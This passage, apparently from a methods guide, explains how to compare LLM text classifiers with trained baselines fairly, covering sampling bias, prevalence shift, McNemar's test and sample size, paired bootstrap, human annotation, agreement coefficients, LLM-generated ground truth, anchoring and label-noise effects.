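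If the items are already labelled, the developer can instead draw equal numbers from each class and then reweight the results to the natural class mix. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, tested classifiers that sort software bug reports into four levels of severity. On a balanced set of 2,000 reports, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.526 and the fine-tuned encoder CodeBERT 0.518. They then reweighted the results to the mix in the original pool, where 49% of reports were "Major" and only 7% "Trivial". Llama's score fell to 0.517 and CodeBERT's to 0.462, so the gap grew from less than one point to 5.5 (95% interval 2.9 to 8.1). This was mainly because most of CodeBERT's "Trivial" labels were now wrong, whereas Llama tended to mislabel reports as "Major", which was now a common class.

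This calculation assumes that each system classifies the reports within a class as it did before, and the interval does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. The pool also leaves out feature requests and reports labelled "normal", the default in the bug tracker, which together make up 80% of all reports.

### Items chosen by keyword or by a model

Using a word list to form strata does no harm if annotators also label messages that contain none of the words, but many datasets contain only the matches. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes keyword search as the main method of earlier studies, which used it because fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how much hate speech such a search misses on Nigerian Twitter. In a keyword-selected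 sample, 7.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of the hate-related or group-related words on their list, compared with 93.8% in a random sample. A bag-of-words classifier trained on keyword matches could therefore do well on a test set of other matches and still miss most of the hate speech in the full stream of tweets.

Choosing test items by a system's own output causes a different bias. If annotators label only the messages that the LLM flagged, the LLM's recall is 100% by construction. If they label only a classifier's errors, its accuracy is zero. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes this point about test sets built to defeat a particular model. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 messages, and 40 of these errors are the same. On a test set of the baseline's 100 errors, the baseline scores 0% and the LLM scores 60%, although they are equally accurate on the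 full 1,000. Collecting "hard cases" from an old classifier's log creates nearly the same problem. The bias can extend to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a filtered test set can be unfairly hard for any system built on the same pretrained model as the filter. An old BERT classifier's hard cases could therefore put a new BERT classifier at a disadvantage against an LLM.

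Pooling the output of several systems reduces the bias only if every kind of system contributes. One of the NaijaHate test sets pools 200 tweets from each of ten trained models, all rated as probably hateful by the model they came from. On this set, an encoder fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 85.3% and zero-shot GPT-3.5 had 60.3%. On a random sample of 30,000 tweets, the figures were 29.7% and 3.1%, so the pooled set had made GPT-3.5 look usable as a detector. The random sample is also weak as a test set, because only about 48 of its tweets were hateful.

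### When prevalence changes after the test

Even a perfect random sample represents only the period it came from. If the data later change, classifiers trained for the task might react differently from zero-shot models. For example, a naive Bayes filter uses the class shares of its training set in the term P(threat), while a zero-shot model has not been trained on the task's class shares. The filter's developer can update P(threat) if the new share is known.

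Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared the untrained Jev with two trained classifiers in October 2026, the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. They resampled the test items of five public datasets to change the class proportions, leaving the texts within each class unchanged. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right, and the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold. They had set that threshold so that 80% of the validation items passed.

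On 50 moderately shifted mixes, Jev worsened significantly more than DeBERTa only on financial sentiment, where its calibration error grew by 1.7 points more and its error rate above the threshold by 2.5 points more. This result is shaky, because the team had used that dataset's test items in earlier checks, and over 2,000 mixes the difference in calibration averaged only 0.4 points. Under much stronger shifts, Jev's calibration error grew more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets, but on two of them the logistic regression's grew more than Jev's, so the results don't clearly separate trained from untrained systems.

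The differences before any shift were much larger. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev was wrong on 42.4% of the answers above its threshold and DeBERTa on 22.4%. A correction that estimates the new class shares from Jev's own probabilities, without labels, reduced Jev's calibration error on shifted versions of this dataset from 27.1% to 25.4%. A correction that also used labelled validation items reduced it to 7.1%. In all these tests, the correct label was among the 3 to 22 options offered. Real shifts usually change the texts as well as the class shares.

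The choice of threshold alone can put one classifier ahead of another. In another study from October 2026, *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, a classifier that used an LLM's knowledge beat its baseline by 0.089 in F1 on diabetes records, with an interval that excluded zero. Both systems flagged every case with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, and diabetes was more common in the test population than in the training population. The lead disappeared when the baseline's threshold was tuned using only data from the training population. In a fair comparison, both systems' thresholds can be tuned.

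Adjusting for a new prevalence can also reduce the share of requests a system answers. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a system answered requests only when its confidence was high enough. When the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, its precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the true class shares brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

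### The same items for both systems

Some messages are harder than others for any classifier, so if the LLM and the baseline get different samples, one may score higher because its sample was easier. Scoring both on the same items removes that source of error. Kanatov and colleagues found their LLMs too slow for all 4,000 test reports, so they ran them on 2,000 and rescored every other classifier on the same 2,000. Messages for which an LLM returned no valid label also have to stay in the count. If the developer drops them, the two systems are no longer tested on the same items.

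Suppose both systems classify the same 500 messages:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 395 | 45 |
| LLM wrong | 30 | 30 |

The LLM is right on 440 messages (88%) and the baseline on 425 (85%). The 425 messages on which both are right or both are wrong have no effect on the gap of 3 points. All of it comes from the 75 discordant items, those that exactly one system gets right. If the systems were equally accurate in the stream, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 45 to 30 would then be. With b and c as the two discordant counts, the statistic is

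χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 30)² / 75 = 3.0

A chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives p ≈ 0.08. Two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven in about 8% of such tests, so these 500 items do not establish that the LLM is better.

Software offers several versions of the test. The exact version computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p ≈ 0.105 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too conservative. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.085. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%.

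To estimate the accuracy gap on a random sample, annotators need to label only the messages on which the two systems disagree. When both systems return the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the message does not contribute to the gap. In the example, annotators would label 75 messages instead of 500, if there are just two classes. However, these labels are not enough to calculate either system's accuracy or recall.

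### How many items are enough

Each test item adds +1 to the LLM's lead if only the LLM is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the true difference in accuracy and q the share of discordant items. The average of these values over n items then has a standard error of √((q − d²)/n), or √(q/n) if the systems are equally accurate. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level, d must be at least 1.96 × √(q/n) + 0.84 × √((q − d²)/n). Solving for n gives the formula that Stata's *power pairedproportions* command takes from Connor (1987):

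n = (1.96·√q + 0.84·√(q − d²))² / d²

| True difference d | q = 0.10 | q = 0.20 | q = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,030 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,870 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 6,470 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,680 | 25,870 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many items. For an existing test set, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection as 2.8 × √(q/n). For the 500 messages above, where q was 0.15, this is 4.8 points. If the LLM's true lead is 3 points, the difference will be statistically significant in only about 41% of tests of that size.

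When a test set is too small, the differences that reach significance also tend to be overstated. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated a true difference of 2 points with 10% discordant items. With 500 items, about a quarter of the simulated tests were significant, and these overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, nearly 80% were significant and the factor fell to 1.1.

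### Why dissimilar systems need more items

For two systems with accuracies of 88% and 85%, q (the share of items that only one system gets right) can be as low as 0.03, if the better system is right wherever the other is. If their errors are unrelated, q is 0.88 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.88 × 0.85, or about 0.23. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives both limits for medical tests. Detecting the 3-point difference takes 260 items in the first case and about 2,040 in the second.

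The counts that Kanatov and colleagues published show where some real pairs fall:

| Pair | Discordant share | Share if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 and CodeBERT | 32.7% | 49.9% |
| CodeBERT and a TF-IDF ensemble | 34.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 37.2% | 49.9% |
| Zero-shot Llama 3 and a TF-IDF ensemble | 50.4% | 49.6% |

The systems trained on the same labels shared many of their errors, even when one was an LLM and the other an encoder. The zero-shot LLM and the TF-IDF ensemble had about as many discordant items as two systems with unrelated errors would. These results come from one dataset and small LLMs, and the discordant shares are high partly because the task is hard. But they suggest that a developer comparing a prompted LLM with a trained baseline should plan for a larger q than published comparisons of two trained classifiers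 imply.

The developer can estimate q by running both systems on the validation set, but a very small pilot is a poor guide. The pilot for *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnosis in intensive care, had 11 discordant cases out of 30, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Those 11 cases split 7 to 4, a difference of 10 percentage points across the pilot, but the researchers planned for a difference of 18 points. Planning for 10 would have required roughly three times as many cases.

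Another option is to set the final number of items partway through labelling. After the annotators label a first batch, someone counts the discordant items without looking at which system is ahead, then puts their share into the formula to work out how many more items to label. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, prove that this does not raise the rate of false positives. In their simulations of a clinical trial designed for 80% power, the procedure reached 83% to 85.5%. The proof depends on the count being blind. A developer who checks the score after each batch and stops when the LLM is significantly ahead will get too many false positives.

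For recall, only items of the relevant class count towards n. Detecting a 5-point difference in recall with q = 0.20 takes about 620 threats. At 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 31,000 messages to contain that many, which is the usual reason to oversample.

### Paired bootstrap and clusters

McNemar's test compares only accuracy. On the bug reports, CodeBERT and the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 split their discordant items 332 to 333, but CodeBERT's macro-F1 was 3.3 points higher (95% interval 0.8 to 5.8) because Qwen found only 21% of the "Minor" reports.

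Kanatov and colleagues obtained that interval with a paired bootstrap. A program draws 2,000 reports at random from the 2,000 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It scores both systems on this new set and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. The method works for F1, precision and weighted scores, but if the original sample was stratified, the program must draw from each stratum separately. The bootstrap can't make up for missing data, because if a class has only five test items, every repetition draws from the same five.

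McNemar's test and the ordinary bootstrap both treat items as independent. Messages from the same conversation or writer are not independent, because a system that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next. For these messages, the bootstrap program should draw whole conversations or writers instead of single messages. More items are also needed. If each conversation contributes m messages and the results within a conversation have a correlation of r, the required n grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × r, known as the design effect. With five messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and 1,740 messages become about 3,130. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of LLMs, applies such a factor to test items written from shared templates. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs of items, its software reports only an interval, marked "insufficient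 sample", and runs no significance test.

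## Annotating the test items

If one of the systems under comparison is an LLM, people still need to label the test set using their own judgment, because another LLM's labels are not independent of that system. This is true even though LLMs now label many kinds of text more accurately than hired annotators do, and for much less money.

### From sample to recorded labels

The work has five steps:

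1. Recruit people who know the language and the subject, and give them a short test on items with agreed answers.
2. Let those who pass label some trial items, and go through the differences with them.
3. Have at least two people label every test item independently and in random order. They see the text and the codebook, but not each other's labels, any system's output or the stratum the text came from. An annotator who knows that a message matched a list of violent words will expect a threat.
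4. Give the items on which they differ to an adjudicator, who chooses a label under the codebook and notes whether the cause was a slip, a gap in the codebook or a text that supports both readings.
5. Keep every individual label next to the final one, with the annotator's identifier and the codebook version. Without them, nobody can later compute agreement, find a careless annotator or score the systems in another way.

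In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected labels for German TikTok comments that might express hostility to immigrants. They recruited eight crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks online) and kept six after a qualification test of 50 comments. All six labelled another 200 comments as a pilot, and three workers labelled each of a further 950. Disagreements were settled by majority vote. To check the labels, an expert who had not seen them relabelled 120 of the 1,200 comments.

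In an earlier pilot, the annotators answered one general question, and their agreement was close to chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement in the next pilot was 0.49. The split also changed the labels from GPT-5.2, which called 30.2% of about 26,000 comments hostile when given the single question and 21.8% when given the two questions. If the annotators answer two questions and the prompt contains only one, the LLM loses points because it was asked a different question.

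Trial items can reveal misunderstandings before they spoil whole batches. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked students to label the sentiment expressed in each sentence towards particular aspects of a restaurant. Two students marked "neutral" for every aspect that a sentence did not mention, instead of leaving it blank. Agreement was about 51% in two of the five batches, apparently because of this misunderstanding, and above 81% in the other three.

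### Experts, crowd workers and LLMs

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 LLM set-ups to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment stood for several people, anyone of a certain kind or one specific person. Crowd workers who had reported expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time and other crowd workers 69.0%, so a test is a safer way to choose annotators than a questionnaire. Seven local students averaged 80.8%. The majority vote of the students and the self-described experts reached 86.2%, and the LLM Kimi K3 reached 94.5%. Only one student did better, with 95.7% on a subset of the comments. Hartmann's own answers counted as correct, and judging by the agreement Hartmann reports, a colleague trained in linguistics matched them on roughly 89% of the comments. Kimi K3 may therefore have come closer to Hartmann than a fellow linguist did.

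In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025), four LLMs from 2024 or earlier also scored higher than 146 university students on all five questions asked about each of 210 Spanish news articles. To produce the correct answers, one author answered the questions, a second coder did the same, and the authors discussed every difference until they agreed. The two coders had initially given the same answer 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the question. When two students read the same article, they agreed only 58% of the time on whether it criticised the municipal government.

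Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did not treat anyone's labels as correct. They labelled 100 texts themselves for each of 14 yes/no tasks from political science, and had 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers apply the same codebooks. On the seven tasks with better agreement, the three researchers had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 with each other. All the LLMs except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the researchers, and crowd workers agreed with them clearly less. The researchers had deliberately skipped joint training so that they had no information the LLMs lacked, and a trained team would probably have agreed more.

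Showing people an LLM's label and asking them to correct it may not save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers took 54 seconds per text without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

| Who labels | Reported cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Several hours to revise 1,000 sentences that already had labels (Donhauser and colleagues) | Habits that a colleague shares and so does not notice |
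| Students | 30 Swiss francs for 48 comments (Hartmann) | Misreading an instruction throughout a batch |
| Crowd workers | About 5 US cents per judgement (Hakimi and colleagues); £0.41 for three judgements on a sentence (Donhauser and colleagues) | Inattention, and quality that varies from person to person |
| An LLM | About 0.1 US cents per comment (Hakimi and colleagues); an estimated 0.25 to 36 US cents per sentence, depending on the model (Donhauser and colleagues) | The same mistake on every similar text |
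| People who see an LLM's label | No time saved (Schroeder and colleagues) | Accepting the LLM's mistakes |

Using an LLM to label a test set saves little money. At 5 cents per judgement, having three people label 1,740 items, the number calculated earlier for a 3-point difference with 20% discordant items, costs about $260. The saving matters more for training sets, which can be many times larger.

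### Agreement coefficients

Raw agreement is misleading when one class is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Suppose annotators A and B label 200 messages:

| | B: threat | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 12 | 8 |
| A: harmless | 8 | 172 |

They agree on 184 messages, or 92%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

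κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if each annotator handed out labels at random, at his or her own usual rates. A and B each call 10% of the messages threats. By chance they would both choose "threat" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the messages and "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so pₑ is 0.82 and

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

If the 184 agreements were divided equally between the classes, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Looking at the rare class alone also helps. A and B used the label "threat" 40 times between them, and in 24 of these cases (60%) the other annotator had chosen it too.

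Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa allows more, and they need not be the same people for every item as long as each item gets the same number of labels. In the same formula, pₒ becomes the share of agreeing pairs of annotators, averaged over the items, and pₑ the sum of the squared class shares among all the labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

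It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can treat confusing "mild" with "moderate" as less serious than confusing "mild" with "severe". All three coefficients are 0.56 for A and B.

A low agreement coefficient on a rare class may depend on only a few items. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha was below 0.45, and with 100 texts, changing a single label could change alpha substantially. Developers should therefore publish the raw agreement, the coefficient and the counts for each class, all from before adjudication.

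### Why agreement does not show correctness

Annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other and be wrong. An LLM that labels the same text repeatedly is an extreme case. Donhauser and colleagues ran Gemma 3 27B five times with different random seeds, and the runs agreed 97% on the simpler of two tasks and 90% on the harder one. For each task, they then trained four kinds of system, once on Gemma's labels and once on an expert's, and tested them against labels from two experts. The systems scored higher with the expert's labels in seven of the eight comparisons, although many of the differences were small. The exception was Gemma, which did better on the harder task when its prompt contained examples it had labelled.

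An agreement coefficient can also leave out the errors that matter. For *IntLawNER* (2026), Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli had Claude Opus 4.6 mark references to treaties, resolutions and other legal sources, and a human annotator then reviewed the marks. Cohen's kappa between the LLM's labels and the reviewed labels was 0.964, but they computed it only where both sets of labels marked exactly the same words. With missed references and wrong boundaries included, the macro-F1 was 0.753. The LLM's F1 for rules of court was 0.044.

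The final labels can be good even when agreement is low. Hakimi and colleagues' crowd workers had an average pairwise kappa of only 0.47, yet the blind expert matched their majority vote on 88.3% of the comments checked and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. Having an expert blindly relabel a random subset tests the labels more directly than any agreement coefficient, provided the expert does not share the annotators' misunderstandings.

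### When competent people disagree

Some texts support more than one reading. In one of the TikTok comments, the writer says that people should be taken as they are, then adds *Leitkultur* with an emoji that signals sarcasm. *Leitkultur* is a loaded word for a dominant culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The writer could be mocking either the dominant culture or tolerance.

Nakamura and colleagues found that both people and LLMs disagree on such texts. On the tasks with better agreement, the LLMs matched one coder on about 89% of the texts that the other two had labelled the same way, and on 66% of the rest. Ambiguity can also come from the codebook. For one task, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Other annotators might improve less, because Nakamura and colleagues had written the rules themselves and were relabelling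 the same texts. Still, an adjudicator should look for a missing rule before declaring a text ambiguous.

For the remaining texts, the simplest solution is a majority vote, which needs no adjudicator and cancels out individual mistakes. However, it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous decision. If the same annotators labelled the training set, a majority vote also favours an encoder that has learned how they tend to label borderline texts.

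An expert's ruling makes more sense when one person or office has the authority to decide, such as the team that will act on the flagged messages. An expert can apply the codebook consistently and give reasons, but the labels also reflect one person's habits. This favors systems trained on that expert's labels over an encoder trained on crowd labels. The expert and the crowd majority disagreed on 12% of the TikTok comments.

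An "ambiguous" class is useful if the user will treat such texts differently, for instance by sending them to a person. For a fair comparison, the LLM then needs a definition of the class in its prompt, and the baseline needs enough training examples of it. It is easier to delete the ambiguous items, as Hartmann did with comments that remained ambiguous even in context. But deleting them usually raises both systems' scores, and the test no longer shows how the systems compare on the most difficult texts.

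Scoring against the distribution of labels preserves disagreement among annotators. If three of five annotators call a message a threat, the answer "threat" earns 0.6 points and "harmless" 0.4. For systems that return probabilities, the developer can measure how close the probability of "threat" is to 60%. This method is the natural choice when readers' judgements really do vary, as with offensiveness. It rewards well-calibrated probabilities, so an LLM that returns only a class name gets no credit for recognising a doubtful case. It also takes many labels per item, because three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time on a message that splits readers in general 60 to 40.

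The choice did not change the ranking in Hakimi and colleagues' study, which compared encoders trained on about 24,800 GPT-5.2 labels with the same encoders trained on 3,800 crowd labels. The LLM's labels gave better results for three of the four encoders, both with majority vote and with two ways of estimating the distribution. With one of those two ways, however, the smallest of the three leads was only 0.3 points of macro-F1.

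A developer can check how much the ambiguous items could matter by adapting a method that Nakamura and colleagues propose for estimating how common a class is. They assign all ambiguous texts to one class, then to the other, and report both results. To compare two systems, the developer counts every ambiguous discordant item as correct for one system, then for the other. In the earlier example of 500 messages, only the LLM was right on 45 and only the baseline on 30. Suppose 20 of these 75 are ambiguous, and the LLM leads 33 to 22 on the rest. With two classes, its overall lead could be anything from 11 − 20 = −9 messages to 11 + 20 = 31, or from −1.8 to 6.2 percentage points. These are extreme cases, but they show that the labels chosen for 20 messages could decide which system wins.

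### Ground truth made by an LLM

When an LLM's labels are used as the correct answers, any system that makes the same mistakes is marked correct on them. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 messages as threats or harmless and gets 100 wrong. Two other systems, a related LLM and a bag-of-words classifier trained on human labels, also get 100 wrong each, so both are 90% accurate. The related LLM shares 60 of the labeller's mistakes, and the classifier shares 10. Scored against the labeller's answers, the related LLM would appear 92% accurate and the classifier 82%.

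| | Related LLM | Bag-of-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, counted as right | 60 | 10 |
| Only the labeller wrong, counted as wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Only the system wrong, counted as wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy | 92% | 82% |

The 10-point gap comes entirely from the labels.

A baseline trained on an LLM's labels can inherit the LLM's mistakes. If the same LLM labels the test set, those mistakes count as correct and the baseline's score is too high, whereas they count as errors if people label the test set. Hakimi and colleagues could detect such mistakes because people had labelled their test set. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 rated more of the TikTok comments about border control as hostile than the crowd did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. Encoders trained on the LLMs' labels made 11% to 39% of their errors with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for encoders trained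 on human labels.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLMs make the same mistakes by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as that model, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

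An LLM may rate its own output too highly, which researchers call self-preference, but shared errors can produce the same result without that bias. Using a labeller from another company removes only part of the problem. In Kim and colleagues' data, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by just 2 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another. Schroeder and colleagues saw the effect between companies on a labelling task, where Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average F1 of 0.44 against human labels and 0.62 against labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.

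Using a panel of LLMs adds limited independent evidence because the models share some of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and a higher one among the most accurate. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. Typed Decision Models do not provide an independent check either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of this overlap might arise because the human raters followed unstated conventions while the models read the written rules in the same way.

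Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence over LLM labels when the two differ. Their results support this for labelling a large collection of texts. When the labels are used to compare classifiers, though, the labeller's accuracy is not enough. Crowd workers may make more mistakes than an LLM, but an LLM's mistakes are more likely to match those of one of the classifiers. LLM-made ground truth is less risky when neither classifier is an LLM or was trained on an LLM's labels.

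### Annotators who see a suggestion

Human review does not restore independence if the reviewers see the LLM's answer first. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid vaccines, using 20 labels. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

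The overlap between GPT-4's labels and the annotators' majority labels rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the interface displayed them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The number of excerpts labeled as describing people who based their decision on data rose from 4 to 19. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time when they worked alone and 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices, so high agreement between annotators does not rule out anchoring.

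GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected some human mistakes, but the experiment had no independent ground truth to check this against. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the labels were subjective. But even if the assisted labels were better, they would be unsuitable for comparing GPT-4 with a classical baseline, because the annotators had seen GPT-4's answers but not the baseline's.

*IntLawNER* shows how hard it is to judge afterwards how much anchoring has biased the labels. The reviewer accepted many of Claude Opus 4.6's suggestions unchanged, and these make up 89.6% of the final labels. Opus 4.6 then came first among the systems tested with five examples in the prompt, with a micro-F1 (computed over all references together) of 87.3%, compared with 84.9% for the best fine-tuned encoder. Anchoring could account for a lead of that size. However, the reviewer did not accept the suggestions blindly,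 cutting the number of references to rules of court from 282 to 83, and without examples Opus 4.6 came only fourth among the LLMs. Determining whether the lead reflects anchoring or better performance would require labels from someone who had not seen the suggestions.

It is safer to show annotators an LLM's output only after they have recorded their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from what they say, used this procedure, and an expert later ruled on the disagreements. The LLM identified some examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian. For a test set, the adjudicator should see the competing labels without knowing which one came from the LLM, and the annotators' original labels should be kept.

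## How wrong labels change the measured difference

Even a carefully annotated test set will contain some wrong labels. Their effect on a comparison depends on how many there are, and even more on whether one system tends to make the same mistakes. Random errors make the gap between two systems look smaller, but a system that has learned the errors in the labels can score higher than a better one.

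### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose annotators sort messages into two classes and slip on a share e of them, whatever the messages say. A system with true accuracy a then gets credit in two situations. Either the system and the label are both right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the messages, or both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e. With only two classes, a wrong answer always matches a wrong label. Together,

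measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

When 10% of the test labels are wrong (e = 0.10), a perfect system scores 90% on average, a 90% accurate system scores 82.0%, and an 86% accurate system scores 78.8%. The gap between the last two shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, from 4 points to 3.2, but the better system stays ahead on average for any e below 0.5.

Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between two systems, so detecting it takes more items. They don't change the share of discordant items, because when two systems disagree on a two-class item, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. The number of items needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.10 the factor is 1.56, which raises the 1,740 items calculated earlier for a 3-point difference to about 2,720.

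With c classes, a wrong answer matches a randomly chosen wrong label with probability 1/(c − 1), so if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e × c/(c − 1). For ten classes and e = 0.10, a gap of 4 points becomes 3.6. The classifiers keep their order as long as e is below (c − 1)/c. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the same limit for the true class to remain the most likely label.

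Random labeling errors distort the scores for a rare class much more than for a common one. If a test set has 10,000 messages, 200 of them threats, and annotators randomly mislabel 2% of each class, they record 196 threats correctly but also record 196 harmless messages as threats, so half of the recorded threats are wrong. A filter that catches 90% of real threats and flags 5% of harmless messages then has a measured recall of 47.5%, while one that catches 75% and flags 1% has a measured recall of 38%. The true difference of 15 points shrinks to 9.5.

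### Learnable errors can reverse the order

The formula for random errors assumes that a system is as accurate on mislabelled items as on the rest. If the errors follow a pattern, a system trained on labels with the same pattern can learn to reproduce them. Let s be a system's accuracy on the correctly labelled items and r the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × s + e × r

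Here is a two-class test set of 1,000 items, 100 of which have the wrong label:

| | LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 sound items | 830 | 860 |
| Repeats the wrong label on the other 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Right on the other 100 | 80 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 85.0% | 93.0% |

The LLM is 2 points more accurate than the baseline but scores 8 points lower on the test. With random errors, an LLM and a baseline this accurate would have repeated only about 9 and 11 of the wrong labels, respectively. Adding more items from the same source would narrow the interval around the wrong difference without correcting it.

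To see when the order reverses, let D be the LLM's lead on the sound items, here 830 − 860 = −30. Let R be the number of wrong labels that the baseline repeats beyond those the LLM repeats, here 70 − 20 = 50. Each wrong label that a system repeats adds an item to its measured score and takes one away from its true score. So

true lead = D + R = 20 items

measured lead = D − R = −80 items

The wrong system scores higher on the test exactly when R is larger than D, ignoring signs. This happens when the systems differ more in how many wrong labels they repeat than in how many sound items they get right. In this test, an LLM that led by 30 on the sound items would still trail by 20 items overall, although its true lead would be 80.

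With more than two classes, a system can disagree with a wrong label and still give a wrong answer. The LLM's true lead is then D + T, where D is its lead in correct answers on the correctly labelled items and T is its lead in correct answers on the mislabelled items. The measured lead is D − R, where R is the baseline's lead in matching the wrong labels. The LLM is better but looks worse when D is between −T and R.

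One mislabelled item can change one classifier's lead over another by at most two items, so if a share e of the labels is wrong, the lead can change by at most 2e. If 3% of the labels are wrong, they cannot account for a lead of more than 6 points. In many published comparisons between LLMs and encoders, the lead is smaller than that.

### Where learnable errors come from

Annotators' habits can cause repeated labeling errors. The students who marked every unmentioned aspect of a restaurant as "neutral" made the same mistake throughout two batches of sentences. A classifier could learn this mistake if such batches were in both the training and the test set. A habit counts as an error only if the codebook rules it out.

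People's labelling errors also tend to follow patterns. People are more likely to mislabel a support message about logging in as "password" than as "delivery". A classifier can easily learn such an error because the mislabelled messages resemble each other and carry the same wrong label.

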